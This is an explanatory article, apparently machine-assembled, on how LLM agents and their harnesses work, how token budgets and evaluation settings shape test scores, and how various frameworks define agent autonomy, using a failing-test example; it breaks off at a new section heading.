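# Defining and measuring autonomy in LLM agents: tool access, context length and budgets

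## How an LLM agent is built and tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, in a loop. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search engine, a file editor or a shell, which is a text interface for running commands on a computer. After each action, the agent gets the result and uses it to choose the next action. Companies use these agents to write software, do research and deal with customers.

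An agent's autonomy usually means how much it does on its own, but the word covers two things that can vary separately. Granted autonomy is how much the people in charge let the agent decide without asking them. Unaided capability is how hard a task the agent can finish without human help. An owner may insist on approving every step of a very capable agent, or let one that is bad at its work decide a great deal. The tester's choices also limit how much of an agent's capability appears in its test score. Distinguishing granted autonomy, unaided capability and test scores takes some knowledge of what an agent consists of and what happens while it runs.

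### Model and harness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools. This software, called the harness, runs the loop, executes the tool calls and manages the text that the model receives. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines the harness as everything except the model. It divides the harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the means by which users add features. Harnesses vary greatly in size. The research agent mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines of Python, a single tool and no coordination of several agents, whereas OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines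 of code.

Many writers use "scaffold" to mean the same software as "harness". Others distinguish the two, but in different ways. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory. Barbaste and colleagues prefer "scaffold" for the core code and "harness" for the finished product around it.

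An agent runs in a loop, which Reid and colleagues describe as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. A workflow, by contrast, is a program that calls a language model at steps whose order the programmer fixed in advance. Agentless, a bug-repair program that Barbaste and colleagues discuss, always locates the fault, writes a repair and validates it, in that order. An agent with the same job might run the tests first, read the documentation, or undo its own repair.

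### One run, from prompt to stop

To start a run, the harness assembles a text for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex. The text contains a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's role and the rules it should follow and can run to hundreds of lines. It also contains the tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, the name of its working folder and, at the end, the user's task.

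A tool definition is a short structured description of a tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes. The definition of Codex's shell tool, for example, lists the command to run, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To make a tool call, the model only writes the tool's name and inputs in a set format, and the harness reads this and executes it. The agent's action space (everything it can bring about) depends on its permissions and network access as well as its list of tools. Codex's built-in restrictions on files and network apply only to its bundled shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own.

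After the model responds, the harness checks the response for a tool call. If there is one, the harness runs it, adds the model's response and the tool's result to the text, and calls the model again. One pass of this loop is a turn. Bolin instead uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the final reply, which may include hundreds of passes.

How the loop ends depends on the harness. Codex stops and returns control to the user when the model writes a message without a tool call, whether to report that the work is finished or to ask a question. This works well in a product with a user present but less well in a test, because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then don't, which would end the run by accident. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page in the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes the usual remedy, which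 is to give the model a submit tool to call when it has an answer. If the model writes a message without calling any tool, the harness automatically replies, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement," and the loop continues.

Otherwise, an agent stops when it runs out of budget, which is the cap on the tokens, turns, time or money it may use on one task. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of a word. A token budget normally limits the total tokens used across all calls in a run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that a run that hits its limit still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect", because the grader has only the unfinished work to judge.

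### The running example: a failing test

In an invented example, a small Python library converts prices from text into numbers, and one of its 42 automatic tests fails. An evaluator gives an agent a fixed system prompt and the task: "Change the code so that all tests pass. Do not edit the tests." The agent has a shell tool, a submit tool and a budget of 500,000 tokens, counting both input and output. Its model can take in at most 200,000 tokens per call. Nobody will answer questions during the run.

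On the first turn the model calls the shell to run the tests. Forty-one pass, and one fails because the code cannot convert "1,200.50" into a number. On the second turn the model calls the shell again to print the file with the conversion code. The code turns every comma into a decimal point, so "1,200.50" becomes "1.200.50", which is not a number. On the third turn the model edits the code to delete commas instead and reruns the tests, all in one shell command. The test that failed now passes, but another fails because the library also has to handle European prices, and "3,50" has become 350.

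In round figures, the three turns might use tokens like this:

| Turn | Tool call | Tokens the model takes in | Tokens it writes | Tokens in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 2,000 | 100 | 700 |
| 2 | Print the file | 2,800 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 3 | Edit the file and run the tests | 4,200 | 200 | 600 |

On the fourth turn, the model might write a better rule that distinguishes the two kinds of comma, call submit with one test still failing, or output a question about which number format the library's users prefer. The effect of that question depends on the harness. In Codex it would end the run and reach a person, but in this test it would use up a turn and the agent would get only the automatic instruction to use its best judgement.

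### Why a run can use more tokens than the context window holds

The working context is the text the model receives at a given step. In the example, it grows from 2,000 tokens on the first turn to 5,000 at the start of the fourth. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) counts only the input, while Bolin also counts the model's output, so the input must leave room for the answer.

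The harness has to send the whole working context with every call because the model keeps no memory of the run between calls. If the fourth call contained only the latest test result, the model would have no record of the task, the file or its own edit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by writing *s* for the agent's complete state, including its history and any stored memory, and *c(s)* for the context that the harness constructs from it. The model's next action depends only on *c(s)*, so anything the harness leaves out does not affect it.

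Resending makes the total grow much faster than the context. Suppose the first call takes in *a* tokens and every turn adds *d* more. The calls then take in *a*, *a + d*, *a + 2d* and so on, and over *N* turns these add up to

*N × a + d × N(N − 1)/2*.

The failing-test run starts at 2,000 tokens and adds an average of 1,000 per turn. At that rate, the 100th call would have 101,000 input tokens, about half the context window, but the 100 calls together would have used 5.15 million. Doubling the number of turns would bring the total to about 20 million. The agent's actual budget is 500,000 tokens, so it has to stop after about 30 turns, when its working context is only 31,000 tokens. A large context window therefore does not guarantee a long run.

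The amount of computation does not have to rise as steeply. Each new text begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and Bolin explains that the provider can store the computation for the repeated part and reuse it, a technique called prompt caching. Total computation then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. The provider can reuse the stored computation only while the repeated text stays identical, so changing the list of tools partway through a run can force it to process everything again. The evaluator decides separately whether reused tokens count against a cap.

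If a run goes on long enough, the working context fills the context window. The harness can then stop the run, drop old messages or replace the earlier history with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

### What an evaluator has to choose

An evaluation of an agent needs a task, a way to grade the result and usually several attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything in a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. In the price library, the agent may report that it has fixed the bug, but the grader judges the outcome by running all 42 tests on the files the agent left behind. Repeated attempts are necessary because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), so it also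 matters whether the score is the average success rate or the chance that every attempt succeeds.

The evaluator must then set the conditions of the run, starting with the model, its version and how much it reasons before acting. A stronger model may recognize immediately that the two kinds of comma need different treatment. A model that reasons at length may also recognize this, but its reasoning uses tokens from the same budget.

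People often overlook the harness when they read an agent's score. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. (The software that assigns the tasks and grades the results is also called a harness, or evaluation harness, but it is separate.) If the model makes a formatting error in a tool call, one harness may prompt it to try again and another may stop. Harnesses also differ in when they treat an agent as stuck. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, prompts the user for a decision after three. In a test with no user, the evaluator has to decide how to handle that prompt.

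To deal with this when comparing models, Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in the same named harness or testing each model in several harnesses and reporting how much the model and the harness each contribute to the results. The first approach requires fewer runs, but the ranking may hold only for that harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) takes the second approach. It gave all harnesses the same tool permissions, budgets and termination conditions, left each with its own prompts, loop and context management, and ran every task four times. With either approach, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls for reporting the model, harness configuration, task environment, budget and test procedure.

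Tools change what the agent can attempt. Without the shell, the agent in the example could not run the tests and would have to guess whether its repair worked. With internet access, it might find the library's published fix and copy it, in which case its success would not show that it could work out the repair itself. The definitions of extra tools also take up space in every call.

How the harness handles context determines what the model can still see late in a run. By default, the UK AISI agent stops when its context window is full. The evaluator can instead set the harness to cut the conversation by about 30% and continue. This gives the agent more turns, but it may lose the original error message or the discovery about European prices, and repeat a repair that has already failed.

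Evaluators must choose a budget's unit as well as its size. Inspect can limit tokens, turns, messages, cost, clock time or working time. UK AISI excludes time spent waiting from working time, for example for a busy server or a person's approval. A 15-minute limit on clock time could therefore fail an agent because its model provider was slow. A turn limit would avoid this problem, but it would favor a model that packs several commands into one tool call, as on the third turn of the example.

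Last, the evaluator decides what humans may do during the run, such as approving or refusing individual actions, answering questions, or stepping in when they see a mistake. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes a setup where an operator can interrupt a running agent and send it a message, which arrives at the start of the next turn and is recorded in the transcript. For the agent with the price library, one sentence about European commas could turn a fail into a pass. If the agent passed, the grader would report the same 42 passing tests whether or not it had help, and only the transcript would show the operator's message.

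## What autonomy means for an AI agent

If the agent in the failing-test example needed an operator's hint to make the test pass, many people would hesitate to say that it worked autonomously. Their reasons would differ because the word has several meanings. "Agent" has no standard definition either. As Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, OpenAI's definition emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow that finishes a task without human involvement could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's if a programmer fixed the order of its steps.

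Writers use "autonomy" to mean freedom from human involvement, a small role for the user, reliance on the agent's own experience, or self-determination. Four systems help distinguish these meanings. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold. A scheduled script backs up a company's files every night. A chatbot without tools answers questions. A coding agent writes shell commands, and a person has to approve each one before the harness runs it.

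### Independence from people

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent works without human direction or oversight. Autonomy ranges from an agent doing only what a person explicitly asked for to an agent deciding for itself what to do and how, with little human involvement.

However, direction and oversight can vary separately. A manager can give an agent a vague goal and watch every step, or give it exact instructions and leave it unsupervised. Anthropic's definition does not settle which of these agents is more autonomous. The nightly script is an extreme case because a programmer specified everything it does and nobody watches it run.

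In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published the working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper treats autonomy as a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement and describes four levels of it. At the lowest level, "no-action autonomy", the system only makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act. With low-action autonomy, the system acts only if a person approves. With medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it, and with high-action autonomy, no person is involved.

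The OECD distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. A thermostat can therefore be autonomous without having agency. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarizes the organization's definition of an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment "with a degree of autonomy", using tools as needed to achieve goals. Because a thermostat also has a degree of autonomy, the rest of the definition has to exclude it.

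Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and they note that approval checkpoints in the harness can control it. The definition needs to cover both deciding and executing, because the coding agent decides on a command independently but cannot execute it independently.

### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

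| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work, and the user gives or refuses permission |
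| 5 | Observer | The agent does the work, and the user watches |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the levels with a request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. If the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot edit its work directly or take control.

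Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent can operate at different levels of autonomy even when the model, tools, environment and request stay the same, so its capability alone does not determine its level.

This argument is sound for granted autonomy, but whether an agent operates at the level its developer chose also depends on what the model can do. A consultant-level (level 3) agent works as intended only if it recognizes when it needs the user and what the user can tell it. Feng and colleagues list the timing of consultation as an open question. If a developer builds a level 3 agent around a model that never notices a reason to ask, the user will in practice be an observer.

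Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, but they define agency differently from the OECD, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A narrow set of tools restricts this capacity. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that often stops for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

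### Reliance on the agent's own experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, calls an agent autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behavior. This is different from freedom from supervision. One of the book's examples is a clock whose maker somehow knows that the owner will travel to Australia on a certain date and could build in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would then show the right time because of its maker's intelligence, not its own.

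By this definition, the nightly script has no autonomy, however long it runs unsupervised. An agent that learns from the result of every command has some, even if a person approves each command first. The definition suits a robot that starts with a few rules and learns the rest by acting. It is harder to apply to a language model, which gets most of its knowledge from training on text before the run begins. How autonomous any LLM agent is depends on whether that training counts as the agent's own experience or as something its developer built in.

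A narrower reading counts only what the agent learns during the run. In the failing-test example, the agent learned from a test result that the library must also handle European prices. A repair that used this information would rest partly on the agent's own experience, although the agent's knowledge of Python would still come from training.

### Self-determination, measured in bits

In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger and colleagues tentatively proposed a mathematical measure of autonomy. They divided the world into a system and its environment, with states *S*ₙ and *E*ₙ at step *n*, and asked how far the system determines its own next state.

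The proposal uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, written *I(X ; Y)*, is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. A vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give the main measure as

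*A = I(S*ₙ₊₁ *; S*ₙ *| E*ₙ*, E*ₙ₋₁*, …, E*ₙ₋ₘ*)*.

Suppose an observer already knows the environment's latest state and the *m* states before it. *A* is how much the system's current state adds to the observer's prediction of its next state. This measure suits a system that cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, the environment's history reflects the system's own earlier behavior, and taking that history as given would hide the system's influence. Bertschinger and colleagues then leave the environment out and use

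*A\* = I(S*ₙ₊₁ *; S*ₙ*)*.

An example needs only two states. The system is either on or off, and the environment is either cold or warm, with equal probability and independently at each step. The system cannot affect the temperature. Three simple rules give these results, taking only the latest temperature as known:

| Rule for the system's next state | *A* | *A\** |
|---|---|---|
| On after cold, off after warm | 0 bits | 0 bits |
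| Always switch to the other state | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch after cold, stay the same after warm | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The system that is on after cold and off after warm is a crude thermostat. An observer who knows the temperature can predict its next state with certainty, so knowing the current state adds nothing. The system that always switches is like a script that alternates between waiting and copying. An observer who knows only the temperature has one bit of uncertainty about its next state, and knowing the current state removes that uncertainty. The script therefore gets the highest score a two-state system can have, although it makes no decisions in the everyday sense.

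The measures disagree about the system that switches only after cold. An observer needs both its current state and the temperature to predict its next state, and neither helps alone. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, call such cases complementary or synergistic. Ingel and colleagues explain the disagreement by splitting up the information about the next state. Both measures include the information that only the system's current state provides. *A* adds the information that the system and environment provide only in combination, while *A\** adds the information that either would provide alone. In this example the whole bit comes from the combination, so only *A* counts it. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute causation to the system or the environment alone in such cases.

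The result can also depend on how far back the observer looks. Suppose the temperature is cold, mild or warm with equal probability, and a better thermostat keeps its current state when the temperature is mild. An observer who knows only the latest temperature needs the thermostat's state a third of the time, so *A* is 1/3 of a bit. If the observer also knows the temperature before that, the thermostat's state matters only when both temperatures were mild, and *A* falls to 1/9 of a bit. As the known history grows, *A* approaches zero, because the thermostat's state was set by some earlier temperature.

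A real thermostat also warms the room, so it and the room affect each other. Bertschinger and colleagues say this makes it ambiguous whether the system or the environment caused a correlation. They propose a causal version of the measure for cases where the interaction structure is known.

For an LLM agent, the main difficulty is where to draw the boundary between system and environment. If the system is only the trained model, its state never changes during a run, so the system scores zero. If the system includes the conversation history that the harness keeps, its next state contains nearly all of its current state, so the score can be very high. Krakauer and colleagues prove that enlarging a system never lowers either measure and can raise both. An evaluator could therefore raise an agent's score by counting its user as part of the system, because the user's help would then count as self-determination.

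Researchers have proposed many other measures of this kind. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* groups a range of them by what they measure: how far a system determines its own internal states, how separate it is from outside influences, or how far its internal mechanisms determine its actions. These measures are little help in judging whether an agent can safely work alone, because a system can determine its own behavior and still behave badly.

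### The definitions applied to four systems

The definitions give very different verdicts on the four systems:

| Criterion | Thermostat | Nightly script | Chatbot | Coding agent with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and oversight | Directed, not overseen | Directed, not overseen | Directed, and the user reads every answer | Directed in its task, overseen at every step |
| OECD level | High | High | No-action | Low |
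| User's role | Observer | Observer | Operator | Between operator and approver |
| Own experience | Hardly any | None | What the user writes | Results of its commands |
| Self-determination | Zero or low | The maximum | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary |

The scales based on human involvement rank the thermostat and the script above the coding agent. Feng and colleagues apply their levels only to systems that contain an AI model, which would exclude the thermostat and the script. But a script that called a model once a night to summarize the news would qualify, and its user would still be an observer. These scales describe how far a person intervenes in a system's decisions, so they work badly for a system that makes almost none. Granted autonomy avoids the problem if it covers both deciding and doing, because the nightly script's programmer has left it nothing to decide,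 even if it is allowed to do a great deal without approval.

The chatbot, by contrast, chooses every word of its answer. It still gets the OECD's lowest autonomy rating because a person decides whether to act on the answer.

The coding agent is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its user approves actions, which suggests level 4. But Feng and colleagues give an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy, and a level 1 agent also waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions. However, a level 1 user does the long-term planning, while the coding agent does its own. The scale combines who makes the plan with how often the user intervenes, and the coding agent has high autonomy by the first measure and low autonomy by the second.

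None of these levels reflects how carefully the person checks. One user may consider the effects of each command, while another approves everything within a second. Both users' agents have low-action autonomy in the OECD's scheme, but the second user's agent can run nearly any command it proposes. An approved command also depends jointly on the agent's proposal and the person's answer, and the information-theoretic measures cannot attribute this kind of interaction to one side.

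### What autonomy does not include

The definitions also differ on whether autonomy is what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do or what it does. Lassiter and Bent define it as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues define it by the agent's design, and Anthropic defines it by how the agent operates. The coding agent may well have the capacity to repair a library without guidance, but it lacks permission to try. The OECD defines autonomy as a capacity but sorts its levels by what people permit.

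"Granted autonomy" refers to what an agent is allowed to do without asking, and "unaided capability" refers to what it can do without help. An evaluator who wants to measure capability usually has to grant the agent much autonomy, because an agent that waits for a person at every step is not working unaided. That permission applies only to the test. A company may read that an agent completed a difficult task alone and still require it to ask before accessing the company's files.

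Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate autonomy from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and it depends on both the agent's abilities and how consequential the environment is. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, for example whether it can break the goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks and subjects in which the agent works well. They grade all four properties on levels from 0 to 5.

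Their ratings of real systems show that these properties can vary independently. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at level 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, 1 for generality and 2 for goal complexity, while Claude gets 3, 3 and 4. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, so a system can be more autonomous than another but useful for far fewer things.

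Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars, and it does not completely separate autonomy from generality. Level 1 agents perform a single automated task, level 2 agents perform a range of tasks, and level 3 agents perform most tasks independently. The number of tasks is a measure of breadth, which generality is supposed to cover. The scale also gives no clear rating for a thermostat. Performing a single task suggests level 1, but a thermostat also performs all of its tasks without oversight, which fits the description of level 5. A driving scale can refer to "all tasks" because driving is a known set of tasks, but for an agent someone has to specify the set.

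Unaided capability contributes to efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but it is not itself one of the four properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by comparing the tasks an agent completes with the effort people need for them. Time horizon uses the same idea. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, a longer time horizon would be evidence of higher goal complexity, but autonomy could stay the same.

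Lassiter and Bent divide agency into five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behavior, and temporal coherence, which means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time. What Russell and Norvig call autonomy would mostly fall under learning and adaptation here. Temporal coherence matters for long runs without supervision, because an owner gets little from leaving an agent alone all night if it forgets its task after an hour.

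### Whether autonomy belongs to the model or the deployment

Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" rather than a fixed property of a model or system. Autonomy depends on how the model behaves, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. Suppose two companies use the same model to repair the price library. One requires approval for every command, and the other lets the agent run until it submits an answer. The two agents differ in autonomy under any definition based on human involvement, so the difference must come from something outside the model.

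Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly hold that an agent's ratings can change when its developers add tools or memory or deploy it differently, even if the underlying model stays the same. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) examines eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and the agent designs of six leading developers, and concludes that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how its developers have built the agent around it. For Jego, an agent's autonomy comes from its system prompt, permissions, sandboxing (isolation from the rest of a computer) and the code that coordinates its steps. A law that classified models by autonomy would therefore leave out much of what determines how freely an agent acts.

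One objection is that models behave differently even in the same deployment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks in a simulated company, with 100 sessions per model. The tasks had missing information, and all three models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it. An owner who switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash without changing any permissions would get an agent that worked with less human involvement.

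These differences may partly reflect the choice of tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where agents could also ask a person for help, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the most on software tasks, with 4.7 questions per task against 2.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5 for GPT 5.3 Codex. But Gemini asked the most on database queries, with 6.6 questions per task against Claude's 4.5. A ranking of models by how often they ask may therefore depend on the kind of work.

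*AgentHabit* (2026) also found evidence of more general habits. It profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, using 23 aspects of behavior that include whether an agent asks clarifying questions. The models' profiles remained recognizable when the researchers built them from entirely different sets of tasks, so differences between models are unlikely to come only from the tasks. But because a profile combines many habits, this does not show that each model's rate of asking clarifying questions is stable by itself.

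A model that asks more often may need more help, in which case the objection would only be about capability. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) suggests that need is only part of the explanation. The researchers let seven open-weight models either answer a question themselves or lose points to consult an expert. All seven sometimes consulted the expert even when this guaranteed a lower score. Under the largest penalty for waiting for the expert, the models still asked for help between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. These models were answering questions, not carrying out long tasks, but the results show that a model can ask for help even when the benefit doesn't justify the penalty.

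Permissions and product design alone do not determine autonomy, because models differ in how often they hand decisions back to a person, which affects how much of its granted autonomy an agent uses. Anthropic's account allows for this, since it includes the model's behavior among the things that shape a deployment. But a tendency to ask is not the same as a level of autonomy. If the evaluator removes the tool for asking, or the harness answers every question with an instruction to use best judgement, a model that asks more often gets no more human help than the others.

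It also matters whether the agent chose to ask. Anthropic notes that stopping to ask a question is in a sense a form of agency. An agent that must get approval for each command has little granted autonomy, and one that decides when to ask has more, even if both consult a person equally often. The content of the question matters too. An agent that asks for a missing password is still making its own decisions, while one that asks which of two repairs to make is handing over a decision.

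### What a claim of autonomy has to specify

Because the definitions differ so much, readers learn little from hearing that an agent is "autonomous" or "more autonomous" unless the writer also specifies whom it is independent of, in which decisions, and over how long a stretch of work.

Definitions of autonomy differ on whom or what the agent is independent of. For most it is the user, but for Russell and Norvig it is the designer, and for Bertschinger and colleagues it is the whole environment. The overseer may also be an AI. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a user if it makes the request, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that an AI system may exercise control. If a second model approves every command that a coding agent writes, the coding agent is independent of people during the run but still cannot act freely.

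An agent may be autonomous in some decisions and not in others. These decisions include choosing the task, dividing it into steps, selecting each action, judging whether the work is finished and deciding what to do with the result. For example, an evaluator may fix the agent's prompt and tools in advance but let it choose the order of its actions. A single autonomy level doesn't show which decisions an agent makes, and two agents at the same level may be making quite different ones.

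A claim about an agent's autonomy needs to specify how long the agent works alone. Feng and colleagues build on a definition from robotics that requires a machine to operate without a human operator for an extended period. An agent that runs one command alone and an agent that works alone all night both act without approval, but a mistake by the second can affect hours of later work. The claim also needs a unit, because turns, elapsed time and the time a person would need for the same work can give different results. For this reason, Anthropic warns against comparing its agents' running times with time horizons.

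For the agent with the price library, a claim that answers all three questions might be: "The agent chose every command and edit for up to 30 turns without help or approval from a person. The evaluator had set the task, tools and budget."

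## Does an agent with a fixed prompt and a few given tools count as autonomous?

In the failing-test example, the agent chose every command within a budget set by the evaluator. The arguments against calling such an agent autonomous are that the evaluator wrote its goal, chose its tools and may have put the plan in the prompt. The test is therefore no evidence of an agent choosing its own goals, but it can still be evidence of an agent deciding how to reach a given goal, unless the tools leave only one workable path or the prompt already describes it.

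### The evaluator wrote the goal

According to this argument, the agent is not autonomous because an autonomous agent governs itself, which includes choosing its own goals, and the evaluator chose this agent's goal by writing "Change the code so that all tests pass."

The evaluator chose the final goal, but the agent set smaller goals along the way. When its first repair broke the test for European prices, it needed a rule to distinguish the two kinds of comma, although the prompt never mentioned commas. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, calls such goals instrumental because they serve a further goal, and counts planning and problem-solving among their sources.

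It is harder to say whether autonomy also requires choosing final goals. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* distinguishes executive autonomy, which is deciding how to achieve a goal, whoever set it, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. He considers motivational autonomy the complete form, and by that standard an agent whose final goals all come from a fixed prompt is not fully autonomous.

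Choosing goals and choosing means are separate, and people often call someone autonomous for choosing only the means. An accountant assigned an audit, for example, may decide alone which records to check and in what order. Falcone and Castelfranchi analyze this kind of autonomy in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), deliberately leaving out whether the agent has goals of its own. They distinguish closed delegation, where a person specifies the task completely and expects the agent only to execute it, from open delegation, where the person specifies only a result or an abstract action. "Replace line 14 with this line" is closed delegation, and "change the code so that all tests pass" is open.

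Someone who delegates an open task also delegates the search for a plan and sometimes the choice between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this the agent's discretion. They point out that people often have to delegate openly because they know too little about the situation to specify the steps. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know why a test fails can't tell the agent which line to replace.

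One weakness of the comparison with an employee is that an employee can refuse. Castelfranchi separates goals imposed on an agent, which leave it no real choice, from goals the agent adopts. An order is a goal of the second kind, because the recipient could disobey and needs some motive to comply. The accountant adopts the employer's goal, perhaps for the salary. It is unclear whether a language model adopts the goal in its prompt or has it imposed. Models refuse some requests, which looks like a choice, but their developers trained them to refuse. That training does not settle the question, since Castelfranchi also lists evolution as a source of goals, and people did not choose the goals evolution gave them. The failing-test run does not help answer it, because the agent has no reason to refuse the task.

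The argument therefore shows that the agent has not demonstrated motivational autonomy, but it does not address executive autonomy. Most definitions based on human involvement require only executive autonomy. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five of their levels with the same user request, so even their fully autonomous agent works on a goal that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* likewise describes agents as starting from a person's command or a discussion with a person. Anthropic's informal definition of autonomy is more demanding. Its high end includes deciding what to do as well as how, so an agent with a fixed goal would fall short of it.

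### The evaluator chose the tools

According to the second argument, an agent chooses its own means only if it chooses its tools. The evaluator chose the tools before the run, so by this standard the means were fixed in advance, just like the goal.

However, an evaluator who limits an agent's options still leaves the agent to choose among them. An agent that makes ten calls with three tools that take no inputs can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences, though most would be useless. A shell allows far more, because its input can be any command. The agent with the price library could write a script that checks thousands of price formats and run it after every edit, which would give it a tool that the evaluator never supplied.

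The argument is much stronger when the tools are few and narrow. Suppose the evaluator replaces the shell with one tool that finds the faulty line, one that repairs whatever line the first tool found, and one that submits the repaired file. Each tool works only once and needs the result of the one before, so only one of the six possible orders works. The model still writes each tool call, but it has nothing left to decide about how to repair the library.

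Like the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe, this agent could still have high autonomy in their sense if it ran without a user. But granted autonomy includes how much an agent may decide, and the evaluator lets this one decide almost nothing.

Giving an agent a tool can also make it more independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as a relation between an agent, a goal and the resources it needs. They argue that belonging to an organization limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources. An agent with a shell, for example, can run the tests itself instead of relying on a person to run them and report the results, although it still depends on the evaluator to keep the shell available.

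Repeated runs can help show whether the tools left the agent a real choice. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure of how consistent an agent's sequence of actions is, which researchers use to assess reliability. For each pair of runs on the same task, the evaluator counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Consistency is 1 minus the average of these results. For example, turning "test, read, edit, submit" into "read, edit, test, submit" takes one deletion and one insertion, so the consistency of those two runs is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

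If both runs succeed, more than one path works. A consistency of 1 would be less informative, since the agent might take the same path every time only because it is the best one.

### The prompt may contain the plan

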